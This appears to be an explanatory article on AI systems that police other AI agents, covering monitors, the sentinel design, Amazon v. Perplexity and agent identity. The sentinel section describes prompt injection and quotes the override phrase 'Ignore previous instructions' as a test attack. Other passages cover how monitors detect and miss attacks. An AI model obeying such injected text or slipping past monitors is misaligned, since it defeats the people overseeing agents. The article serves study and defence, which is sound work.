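# Design problems for AI systems that enforce rules on other AI systems

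## What it means for one AI system to enforce rules on another

AI agents are programs, most of which run on large language models, that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, operating other software, buying and selling goods, and editing files. An *enforcer* is an AI system that detects, judges or penalises rule-breaking by other AI systems. Companies and platforms that host many agents have begun to use enforcers. The main practical reason is that there are too many agents for people to read everything they do. Microsoft (2026) reported in *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents on Agent 365, its platform for keeping track of them, since the launch in May 2026.

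Enforcement involves three parties besides the enforcer. A *subject agent* is an AI agent whose conduct the enforcer may judge. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for it. The *rule-maker* is the body that writes the rules the enforcer applies.

In a hypothetical marketplace, agents from many operators trade with one another. The company that owns the marketplace is the rule-maker, and one of its rules is "no misleading product claims". A small electronics shop is an operator, and the agent it deploys to list and sell its stock is a subject agent. The company also runs an enforcer, which reads listings and messages and can act against sellers.

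### Prevention by design and enforcement afterwards

The marketplace can make its rules hold in two ways. The first is to make a forbidden action technically impossible, which is called *prevention by design*. For example, if the payment system holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery, no seller can take it early, and nobody needs to watch for sellers who try. The second is to leave the action possible, look for violations, and penalise the ones it finds.

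This distinction comes from research on normative multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science that studies how explicit obligations, permissions and prohibitions can coordinate independent programs. In 1993 the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot used the word *regimentation* for prevention by design, and contrasted it with systems in which violations can happen and the designer has to specify what follows from them. Later in the 1990s, researchers near Barcelona built "electronic institutions", software environments that imitated human institutions. One of the earliest copied a Spanish fish auction. Agents could make only the moves that the current stage allowed, so a bid out of turn never reached the auctioneer. During the 2000s other researchers added norms that agents could break, along with programs that looked for violations and applied sanctions.

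A fish auction has a small set of legal moves, and software can tell from the form of a message whether it is one of them. Form alone doesn't show whether a message is misleading, because that depends on facts about the product and on what a buyer would take the words to mean. A marketplace could eliminate misleading sentences by banning free text and making sellers fill in fixed fields for weight, capacity and price. But this would also remove much of what makes language-model agents useful in trade, and a seller could still enter a false number for capacity.

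The marketplace is also an *open* system, meaning that agents from different makers can join it. The company did not write these agents, so it cannot build restraint into them. It controls very little beyond the channels through which they act. Some misconduct also can't be stopped by blocking a single forbidden act, because three messages that are harmless on their own may together mislead a buyer.

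An AI system that screens every claim before publication is still an enforcer, though it acts early. It lets some misleading claims through, so sellers can still break the rule, and it blocks some honest ones, so honest sellers still need somewhere to complain. Real systems tend to prevent the violations that software can identify from a claim's form, and rely on detection and penalties for the rest.

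### One case from listing to appeal

Suppose the shop's agent lists a portable battery as "charges your laptop twice". The battery stores 74 watt-hours, of which perhaps 60 reach the laptop after losses. That is enough to charge a very small laptop with a 30-watt-hour battery twice, but a laptop with a more common 55-watt-hour battery only about once.

The enforcer first needs authority over the seller. It clearly has that authority here, because the shop accepted the marketplace's terms when it registered its agent, and the listing is on the marketplace. If the agent had made the same claim in a private email to a customer, the enforcer might have had no authority to act.

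The enforcer also has to interpret the rule, whose four words leave open whether a claim is misleading if it is true of only some laptops. It needs a working definition, for instance that a claim misleads when it would give a typical buyer a false belief that matters to the purchase. It also needs to apply the same definition to the next seller.

The enforcing system has as evidence the text of the listing, the time of publication, the manufacturer's data sheet, and the agent's replies to buyers' questions. A rival's agent may also have filed a *peer report*, an accusation that one subject agent files against another. Because the rival would benefit from the listing's removal, the enforcing system has reason to check the report against the data sheet.

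If the enforcer now puts the probability of a violation at 0.8, the penalties it can apply depend on the *standard of proof*, which is the probability of guilt it must reach before applying a given penalty. The marketplace might set this standard at 0.7 for an order to reword a listing and 0.95 for a suspension. The enforcer could then hide the listing until the agent names the laptops it is referring to, but it could not suspend the agent. Another possible penalty is a fine taken from the shop's deposit. The choice of penalty matters because a shop can replace a suspended agent with a new copy in minutes, while a fine affects the shop itself.

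The shop's owner appeals, pointing out that the listing's title read "for 11-inch laptops" and that the enforcer had looked only at the description. A reviewer who took no part in the original decision restores the listing and removes the violation from the shop's record. The enforcer had interpreted the rule sensibly, and 0.8 was a fair estimate given the evidence it had examined, but that evidence was incomplete. The marketplace should therefore change only what evidence the enforcer collects.

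### Guardian agents, Moltbook and laboratory monitors

Companies already use enforcers of this general kind. On 19 October 2026 Microsoft announced features for organisations that want to contain the risk from their own agents. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) places these features in the Microsoft 365 E7 business subscription and in Project Perception, a security product. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company calls the danger "agentic insiders". An agent with access to a firm's data and tools resembles an employee who could do damage from within. Guardian Agents watch for this. According to *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* (Radar Digital, 2026), they continuously analyse signals about identity, permissions, data, network, cloud and the environment in which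 an agent runs, and calculate how risky its behaviour is.

Enforcement responses vary in severity. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) listed blocking an agent from making changes, requiring human intervention and shutting the agent down. Radar Digital gave the example of an expense-approval agent that starts acting outside its role. A Guardian Agent might let it keep reading records but stop it from altering them. As a preventive measure, Microsoft also proposes to give agents on company computers their own identities and limit their permissions to authorised tasks, so that an agent does not inherit every privilege of the employee who runs it.

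People keep control of the most important policies and decisions, while Guardian Agents handle checks and quick responses. Hayete Gallot, Microsoft's head of security, conceded that seeing what an agent does is not enough to understand why it did it. This limit applies to any enforcer that relies on behaviour. The Guardian Agents were in private preview in October, and in November Microsoft (2026) made the wider product generally available as Microsoft Perception, with security teams approving critical actions.

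Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people may only watch, is a much looser arrangement. It opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, built it with the help of a personal agent named Clawd Clawderberg, then put that agent in charge of moderation. Schlicht said at the time that the agent deleted spam and hid the posts of abusive accounts on its own initiative. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that five days after Schlicht began work, the site claimed 1.5 million agents and more than 124,000 posts, but it suffered from spam and coordinated manipulation by cryptocurrency promoters, and had persistent trouble establishing which users were really bots.

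That last problem undermines a moderator more than the spam does. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported what researchers at the security company Wiz found when they inspected the site's database: about 17,000 human owners stood behind more than 1.6 million registered agents. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, had told an agent to register a million accounts and it had done so. Banning one account costs such an operator nothing. Nagli also obtained credentials that would have let anyone pose as any agent on the site, and could edit any existing post. Until Moltbook patched these holes, a moderator that punished an agent for a post had no firm ground for thinking that the agent had written it. (How ordinary agents on Moltbook react to one another's rule-breaking, which researchers have also studied, is a separate question from who moderates them.)

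AI laboratories monitor the agents that their own staff use for programming and research. A monitoring model reads the record of an agent's actions, often along with its written reasoning, and flags suspicious runs for a person to examine. The laboratory writes the rules, operates the agents and owns the monitor. This settles most questions of authority but raises others about independence, since the same company may have trained both the monitor and the agent, and the two may then fail on the same cases.

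### The sentinel architecture

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes a design in enough detail to show what an enforcer consists of. In the design, agents from different vendors share a conversation. Anything one agent writes there can influence every agent that reads it, which makes the conversation a good target for *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in text that an agent will process. Gosmar and Dahl think it is impractical for each agent to defend itself in an open system, because every vendor would have to repeat the work, the protection would be uneven, and an agent that sees only its own part of the conversation cannot notice that two others are working together.

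One proposed alternative splits enforcement between two kinds of dedicated programs. Sentinel Agents detect problems and report them to a Coordinator Agent, which sets the policies and decides how to respond. The Coordinator Agent can change the policies, revoke an agent's access, or quarantine the agent.

A sentinel reads the messages, including who sent each one and when, and can combine several methods of detection. Fixed text patterns catch well-known attacks, such as a request to ignore previous instructions. Behavioural checks detect patterns that appear only over time; the prototype flags any sender that posts more than eight messages in ten seconds. A language model reads each message in context and scores it between 0 and 1 for several kinds of risk. A sentinel can also check factual claims against trusted sources, and the marketplace would need this ability most. In Gosmar and Dahl's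 example, an agent gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 500 metres, and the sentinel finds the figure is 324 metres and records the discrepancy along with the source.

A sentinel's position determines what it can do about a message. If all traffic passes through it, it can block a message or remove the harmful part before anyone else reads it, but this delays every message. It can also run beside a single agent and guard that one closely. Or it can listen to the whole conversation, which gives it the broadest view but no power to stop a message in time. The prototype works this last way because its language model is slow. On a laptop, the model took about nine seconds per message, while the text patterns and behavioural checks took well under a millisecond. Faster hardware would narrow that gap, but on the laptop the language model had to check messages after they were delivered.

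Gosmar and Dahl tried the prototype on three agents that plan a trip together. When the agent selling bookings wrote "Ignore previous instructions", the sentinel alerted the Coordinator, which quarantined the sender, dropped its later messages, and posted the decision where all the agents could see it.

No person took part in that quarantine. Escalation to human review is among a sentinel's powers, and Gosmar and Dahl want the thresholds for intervention and the means of human override to be explicit. But they fix no score or level of severity at which a case must go to a person, so whoever deploys the system has to choose one. The choice has consequences, as the test results make clear. Gosmar and Dahl had a language model write 1,000 messages, half of them attacks and half harmless, and ran their detectors over them. The best detector was a fairly small language model, Gemma 4 12B, working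 alone:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 419 | 81 | 500 |
| Harmless messages | 57 | 443 | 500 |
| Total | 476 | 524 | 1,000 |

Four quantities that matter to every enforcer come straight out of these counts:

- The *true positive rate* is the share of real violations that the enforcer flags: 419 of 500, or 83.8%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 57 of 500, or 11.4%.
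- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real violations: 500 of 1,000, or 50%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real violations: 419 of 476, or 88%.

The true and false positive rates describe the detector, at least on messages like these. Precision also depends on the base rate, which Gosmar and Dahl set at one half when they built the collection. The same detector would have much lower precision in a market where most sellers are honest.

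Adding detectors did not always improve detection. When Gosmar and Dahl counted a message as an attack if either the text patterns or the language model flagged it, the patterns caught no attack that the model had missed and added 27 false alarms. These were legitimate messages containing suspicious phrases, such as an agent might write when quoting an attack to warn others. The behavioural check also raised false alarms in a separate set of longer conversations, flagging all 25 in which someone had legitimately repeated a question.

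For the marketplace, the breakdown by type of attack is more worrying than the totals. The model caught all 100 attempts to extract data but only 68 of the 100 messages that contained false statements, unsupported statements, or prompts meant to produce fabrications, which is the category closest to misleading product claims. The test did not include the lookup in trusted sources, so the model had to rely on its own knowledge for these messages, and larger models might well do better. The model also often misclassified the attacks it caught. It flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks, in which a sender poses as someone else, but put only 8 of the 50 in the right category. Gosmar and Dahl note that a sentinel could not safely use such labels to choose between quarantining an agent and revoking its credentials.

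## Which agents an enforcer has authority over

An enforcer's authority over an agent can have four sources: control of the place where the agent acts, a contract with the agent's operator, an identity or certificate the agent carries, and public law. Control of the place is the simplest. In Gosmar and Dahl's trip-planning test, for example, the Coordinator Agent could quarantine another agent because it controlled the conversation they were both in. The differences between these sources matter most when several companies are involved in the same action.

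Suppose the electronics shop's agent hires a copywriting agent, run by another company in another country, to write its listings. The copywriting agent is a *sub-agent*, an agent that does part of another agent's task. It writes that the battery "charges your laptop twice", and the shop's agent posts the claim.

The marketplace runs the site, so its enforcer can hide the listing no matter who wrote it. If the shop's agent had lent the sub-agent its login, the enforcer could also end that session without knowing whose agent was using it. But the sub-agent runs on the copywriting company's computers, so the enforcer cannot shut it down or prevent it from writing the same sentence for sellers on other sites. A company that hosts an agent has much more control over it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions an NVIDIA platform that confines each agent to a sealed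 software environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Here the host is the copywriting company or its cloud provider, and the marketplace has no authority over either.

The shop accepted the marketplace's terms, which can make it responsible for everything posted through its account. The enforcer can then take a fine from the shop's deposit without determining which agent wrote the sentence. It cannot fine the copywriting company, which has no contract with the marketplace. The marketplace could require sellers to hire only sub-agents whose operators have accepted its terms, but that would rule out many useful ones. Otherwise the shop has to recover its loss from the copywriting company under any contract between them, and they may disagree about whether one exists. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the law about people who act on behalf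 of others to AI agents, and asks whether an AI agent may delegate to other agents at all. If the shop never authorised its agent to hire anyone, it may dispute the bill.

Certification works across borders more easily. The copywriting company might belong to an international registry whose members promise not to write misleading claims, and its agent might carry the registry's credential. The marketplace's enforcer can check that credential wherever the company is based, and can report the misleading sentence to the registry, which can withdraw the credential. Losing it would hurt the sub-agent's business wherever customers ask for it. This authority comes from the conditions the company accepted when it joined the registry. If an operator never joined, the marketplace can only refuse its agent entry on this basis.

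Public law applies whether or not anyone agreed to it. Many countries forbid misleading claims to consumers, and a company may not escape liability by blaming its software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A regulator could therefore pursue the shop. It might pursue the copywriting company too, but it would probably need help from that company's country to collect a fine. A marketplace's enforcer has none of these powers. It can pass evidence to a regulator, and the marketplace can sue if a statute gives private companies that right. Amazon sued under such a statute to keep an AI shopping agent out of its store.

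### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's store about a year before the dispute became public in November 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Perplexity agreed, but its agents returned to the store when it released Comet. The law firm Ropes & Gray recounts that Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant its own *user-agent string*, the line of text that browsing software uses to identify itself to a website. That string would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued when these failed.

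Amazon had contract terms that might have covered the case. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes Amazon's Conditions of Use, which ban "robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". But Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. It carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue.

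On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. Chesney thought the question close but expected Amazon to win, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Her reason, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, was that Amazon had not authorised the access, and it made no difference that customers had let Perplexity's assistant into their own accounts. The order barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way.

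Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and on 17 March SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported that two appeal judges had suspended it. Civil-liberties groups then urged the court to reverse Chesney's order, in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the browser maker Mozilla joined.

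A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. The main question in Judge Milan Smith's opinion was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when a Comet user asks the assistant to shop. The panel answered it by tracing where the data goes. Comet runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. The opinion concludes that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). It needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity, but Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

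The panel read "access" as entering a computer system. The statute punishes "whoever" does this, which the panel took to mean a person. It classed the assistant as a tool, however advanced, and concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers, not Perplexity. Power Ventures had lost an earlier case to Facebook because it directly caused messages to go out on Facebook's site. In a case involving BrandTotal, a court had declined to extend the CFAA to a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. As Ropes & Gray note, Perplexity's assistant did more than that extension. But the developer's servers did not contact the platform's in either case, and the panel treated this as decisive.

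The rule that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour also counted against Amazon, whose reading could have exposed its own customers to prosecution for using an AI browser. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. For instance, Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product.

*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A developer might still count as the one gaining access if its servers contacted the site directly or if it controlled its agent more closely. This makes the ruling hard for an enforcer to apply. Two shopping agents can behave identically on the page, but if their makers route data differently, different parties may be legally responsible, and the platform may be unable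 to see that difference. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Platforms can still use contracts to restrict access. Ropes & Gray point out that the panel, in a footnote, left Amazon free to restrict who enters its store through the terms its customers accept. Wilson Sonsini list other claims that the panel did not decide: trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here its servers), tortious interference, which includes inducing someone to break a contract, and the federal ban on getting around technical locks on copyrighted material. Such claims can succeed where a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) fails. The data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting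 public LinkedIn pages did not breach the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in a judgment for LinkedIn with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

Platforms can still block agents. In September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that shoppers saw a notice saying an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. That complaint also relies on contract law, and it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

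The notice about Muse names the customer as the party that agreed to the terms. A marketplace can fairly comfortably fine a seller under its terms, but a retailer will be reluctant to sue its own shoppers over the software they use. The case also makes it harder to say who operates a shopping assistant, because the user decides what to buy while Perplexity runs the model that works out how to buy it. Under one statute, the panel treated the user as the person acting, but it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the same conduct.

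### Thin and thick identity

Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon evidently recognised it by other signs, but its earlier attempts to block Comet had failed. Whatever the basis of its authority, an enforcer needs to know whose agent it is dealing with, because otherwise it can't tell which contract, certificate or country's law covers that agent.

Agents are much harder to identify than people. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home's internet connection. The copies consult models from other companies and send out a group of cheaper agents, which consult an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The cheaper agents no longer exist.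 The record shows that a particular build of the assistant approved the route, but nobody admits to running that build.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity that would matter in law. *Thin identity* ties each action to a human principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. They compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers. *Thick identity* separates the agents from one another as persistent units with stable and coherent goals.

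In the marketplace, thin identity is enough to settle many cases. If the shop runs twenty copies of its selling agent and one posts a misleading claim, the enforcer can fine the shop without working out which copy did it. The same holds if the agent splits the work among sub-agents, provided the shop is responsible for all of them. The shop also remains liable if it replaces the agent's language model but keeps the same account name and stored memory. However, two years of honest listings are then weak evidence of how the agent will behave. Suspending one copy also achieves little if the other nineteen would post the same claim. To predict an agent's behavior or suspend it effectively, the enforcer needs something closer to thick identity.

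Legal scholars disagree about how much closer. One school of thought, which Arbel and colleagues associate with the law professor Jack Balkin, holds that the law only has to divide rights and duties among people. In this view, a fine gives the shop a reason to choose a better agent and supervise it. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews, in pursuit of goals that may differ from their owners', so the law will sometimes have to give the agent itself a reason to behave. A penalty can do that only if it falls on the right agent. Which view is right depends on how far operators can control the agents they deploy. For example, a small shop can read forty listings a week but not ten thousand conversations with buyers.

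Arbel and colleagues propose the *A-corp*, a corporation that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each official act would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, so the act could be traced to the owners, which gives thin identity. They expect thick identity to emerge over time. Since AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, the systems in charge of an A-corp would share control only with systems whose goals they trusted. Badly run A-corps would lose their assets and disappear.

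The proposal's argument for thin identity is stronger than its other half, which relies on slow competition and on AI managers with long-term plans. An agent that exists for one afternoon to sell forty batteries has little reason to look after an A-corp's assets. The certificate also leaves a gap, because an unsigned message can still mislead a buyer even though an unsigned contract or payment has no legal effect under the scheme. The marketplace would have to refuse unsigned messages as well.

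### Agent IDs and certificates, step by step

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides identifying agents into three parts. *Identity binding* establishes who a person or company is, then links that identity to an agent or its actions. *Certification* makes, verifies and revokes claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has given it. An *agent ID* identifies one running instance of an agent and links to information about it, including its certificates. Each instance has its own user, memory, tools and history of interactions, so two copies of one program can have different IDs and deserve different treatment.

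In the marketplace, the shop's owner might first prove the shop's identity with a business registration and a bank account. The marketplace then issues an ID for the selling agent and links it to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software keeps the private key, and anyone may know the public one. An independent tester then checks that the agent consults the manufacturer's data sheet before it states a battery's capacity. The tester signs a certificate that records this finding, the agent's ID, the model version and an expiry date.

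When the agent connects, the marketplace sends it a random number. The agent's software signs the number with the private key, and the marketplace checks the signature with the public key. It then checks the tester's signature on the certificate, the expiry date, and whether the tester has withdrawn the certificate. The whole process takes a fraction of a second and shows that whoever connected holds the right key, but a copy of the agent that includes the key would also pass. Each copy therefore needs its own key, ideally stored in hardware from which it can't be extracted. The certificate should also lapse when the shop changes the model, because the tester examined the old one.

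Revoking a certificate is harder than issuing one. The tester can publish a list of withdrawn certificates, but a marketplace that refreshes its copy every hour may admit a disqualified agent for up to an hour. At one message a second, that agent could send 3,600 messages. Certificates that expire after ten minutes cut the maximum to 600 messages, but then every honest agent has to renew that often, and an outage at the tester would stop them all from trading.

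The marketplace also has to decide what to revoke. Withdrawing the certificate about data sheets might remove only the agent's right to describe technical products. Cancelling its ID shuts out that instance, though the shop could register another unless the marketplace also bars the shop. If a sub-agent trades under permission from the shop's agent, that permission should end when the shop's agent loses its own. Otherwise a suspended seller could keep trading through its sub-agents. A revoked agent can still run, because revocation is only a signal to others to stop dealing with it.

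Much of the technology already exists, and Blycha and colleagues describe it as maturing quickly. But they object that current protocols can show that an agent exists and that somebody gave it technical permission to act, not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to give the permission. They propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, along with legal instruments that software evaluates when the agent acts. In the copywriting example, a valid login would get the sub-agent into the shop's account, and the marketplace could use the registry to find out which company is legally responsible for the sub-agent.

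### When two enforcers give incompatible orders

One agent can be subject to several enforcers at once. Suppose the marketplace's enforcer orders the shop's agent to correct its battery listing within an hour or face suspension. Five minutes later, a security enforcer that the shop rents from its software supplier notices the agent editing listings unusually fast and orders it to change nothing until the owner, who is asleep, has reviewed its work. Both enforcers have authority under a contract with the shop, but the agent can't obey both orders.

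The simplest priority rule is that the agent follows whichever order came first. Under this rule, the agent would go on editing, perhaps while under an attacker's control. The rule also favors whichever enforcer gives its order first, so a dishonest operator could have its own enforcer issue a standing order to change nothing, then cite that order whenever the marketplace complained.

The agent could instead follow the more restrictive order. This suits cases where doing nothing is harmless, which is why an agent that may be out of control should generally stop. In this case, it would leave the misleading claim in front of buyers. It also gives every enforcer a veto, so one faulty enforcer could halt an agent that all the others had cleared.

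A ranking by legal force works better when the orders have different sources. A court order should outrank the marketplace's terms, which should outrank the shop's preferences about how its listings read. But the ranking can't resolve a conflict between two contracts of equal standing, or between the laws of two countries when one requires the shop to hand over customer records and the other forbids their export. No enforcer can settle the conflict between the two countries' laws, and the shop may have to leave one of the two markets.

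For the battery listing, the best rule is to let each enforcer act directly on what it controls. The marketplace hides the listing, the security enforcer keeps the agent frozen, and neither needs the agent to do anything. This wouldn't be enough if the marketplace had ordered the agent to write to past buyers, since only the shop may know how to reach them. A person would then have to decide which order the agent should follow, and the marketplace should extend its deadline in the meantime, but only after seeing a signed copy of the conflicting order. Otherwise operators would invent conflicts to gain time.

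Blycha and colleagues ask what the chain of command should be when a single organisation's agents conflict, and they find that the law resolves such conflicts slowly and after the event, if at all. A manager can impose an answer within one organisation, but a marketplace and a security supplier have no common manager, so they would need to agree on a priority rule before their agents first conflict.

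### Surveillance and the exclusion of small operators

If every agent had to carry an ID, whoever collected the IDs could learn a lot about the agents' users. An agent that buys medicine, books travel and reads the news leaves a more complete record of its user's life than any one shop now holds. Small operators also object that a large company can spread the cost of tests and registration over millions of agents, while a hobbyist with one agent can't.

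In response to the first worry, Chan and colleagues say that binding an agent to an identity doesn't require publishing the identity. A credential could reveal only that some real person is responsible for the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone needs it for legal action, much as internet providers can share customer information in a criminal investigation. This would stop an ordinary seller from profiling a buyer, but it would do less to limit the state, and the intermediary's database would be a tempting target for thieves. Users would keep more privacy if the intermediary stored only the link between a name and an ID than if it also logged every time a site checked the ID.

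Exclusion is the harder problem, because a platform may want to exclude agents for reasons unrelated to safety. Amazon runs its own shopping assistant, and SiliconANGLE suggested that the company also had advertising revenue to protect, since agents don't look at advertisements. If Comet had identified itself in its user-agent string, it would have been accountable, but Amazon could also have blocked it easily. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, saw merit on both sides in comments on McCarthy's article. Server operators need the power to exclude so that they can fend off attacks, but they will claim more power than they need. And if every site sets its own conditions, ordinary users may break some of them without knowing.

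Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, and this objection applies most strongly to that policy. A marketplace could relax the requirement when less is at stake. An agent that only reads listings might need no ID, one that buys might need proof that a real person will pay, and one that sells might need a verified operator. A small seller who can't afford certification could instead leave a deposit, from which the enforcer could deduct fines. But deposits also favour operators with money, and none of these measures restrains a platform that wants to keep out a rival. To restrain such a platform, someone else has to decide which IDs are valid, and the platform has to give a reason when it rejects an agent with a valid ID.

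## Turning a written rule into a decision about a case

Even when the marketplace has clear authority over the electronics shop, its enforcer has to decide whether a particular sentence breaks the rule "no misleading product claims". Legal philosophers have long argued about how to get from a rule's words to such a decision. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but Hart asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning with a "penumbra of debatable cases" around it.

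Legal theorists call this *open texture*, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued, as Thornton notes in *Closing In on Open Texture*, that language is necessarily open-textured. Careful drafting can reduce the number of borderline cases but can't eliminate them, because people keep inventing things the drafter never thought of.

Logic doesn't settle cases in the penumbra, so in Hart's words "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". Hart also described a bad way to decide, which is to pick out a few features of the standard case and treat them as a definition. If a vehicle is whatever normally travels on land, carries a person and propels itself, then a rule against vehicles in the park must ban a child's electric car and admit bicycles. An enforcer could make the same mistake with misleading claims. The standard one is a false number, so the enforcer might look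 only for false numbers and pass a listing that gives a battery's capacity correctly but omits that the manufacturer has recalled it.

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied that even the easy cases depend on the rule's purpose. Suppose some citizens want to mount a working wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller also considered a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller thought a judge could reasonably fine the second man and release the first. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller held that a rule's language alone could never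 determine a legal outcome.

In the marketplace, the enforcer's decision depends partly on what it has been told. If it receives only the four-word rule against false product claims, it has to guess the rule's purpose. A mug listing that says "makes Mondays disappear" literally makes a false product claim, but an enforcer that knows the rule exists to protect buyers from bad purchases will allow the listing.

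### Precise rules and broad standards

The marketplace could replace its broad rule with precise ones. For example, one rule might let sellers state how many times a battery charges a laptop only if the listing names the laptop. Compliance would be easy to check, but the rule would prohibit some vague claims that misled nobody, and it wouldn't cover "lasts all day".

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. A *rule* gets its content before people act, while a *standard* gets its content afterwards, when somebody applies it to what they did. "No misleading product claims" is a standard in this sense. Rules usually cost more to write because the drafter has to work out the answers in advance, while standards usually cost more to apply because the adjudicator has to work them out each time. A rule therefore makes sense when the same kind of case comes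 up often.

Precise rules can take far more cases to pay for themselves when a language model applies them instead of human reviewers. In a hypothetical example, drafting precise rules about batteries costs the marketplace $40,000 more than relying on the standard. If applying a rule saves $8 of a human reviewer's time per case, the drafting pays for itself after 5,000 cases. If a model applies either one for a fraction of a cent, and the rule saves a tenth of a cent per case, the drafting pays for itself after 40 million cases.

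So if judging cases takes little effort, there is much less reason to write precise rules. But Kaplow gave a second reason for them, which is that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A standard leaves them guessing. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search and prediction makes this uncertainty less of a drawback. Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect machines to go further and translate a lawmaker's broad goals into a vast catalogue of simple commands called *micro-directives*. In the marketplace, the shop's agent could submit a draft listing and get a yes or no before publishing it. The shop could then rely on a standard almost as if it were a rule, provided that the enforcer would give the same answer later.

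### Four ways to give an enforcer its rule

On Wednesday the shop's agent lists a battery for $60 with free delivery and adds, "this is the best price this week". The shop charged $65 on Monday, and since Tuesday a rival has offered the same battery for $58 plus $6 delivery. The claim is true if it refers to the shop's own prices, false if it refers to list prices across the marketplace, and true if it refers to total prices including delivery.

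The marketplace could write its rule as executable code. The program takes structured data, such as prices and dates, and returns a yes or no. It might search for the phrase "best price this week", look up every listing of the same product from the past seven days, and flag the claim if any list price was lower. It would find the rival's $58 and flag the shop. It would also give the same result on every run, and the shop could check each step. The trouble is that the programmer has decided that "best" covers the whole marketplace and that delivery doesn't count, perhaps without noticing that there was anything to decide. The program would also miss "you won't find it cheaper before Sunday". (Code that encodes rules as permitted moves from one state to another bears mainly on penalties, and comes up there.)

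Language models can now write such code from a policy document, but they may misread the document. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a chain of models that converts written access policies, which govern who may do what with which records, into executable rules. In a test, another model reworded some of the policy sentences without changing their meaning, and conversion accuracy on one set of 38 sentences dropped by 7.9 percentage points. With so few sentences, the true effect could be anything from no drop to a drop of about 20 points.

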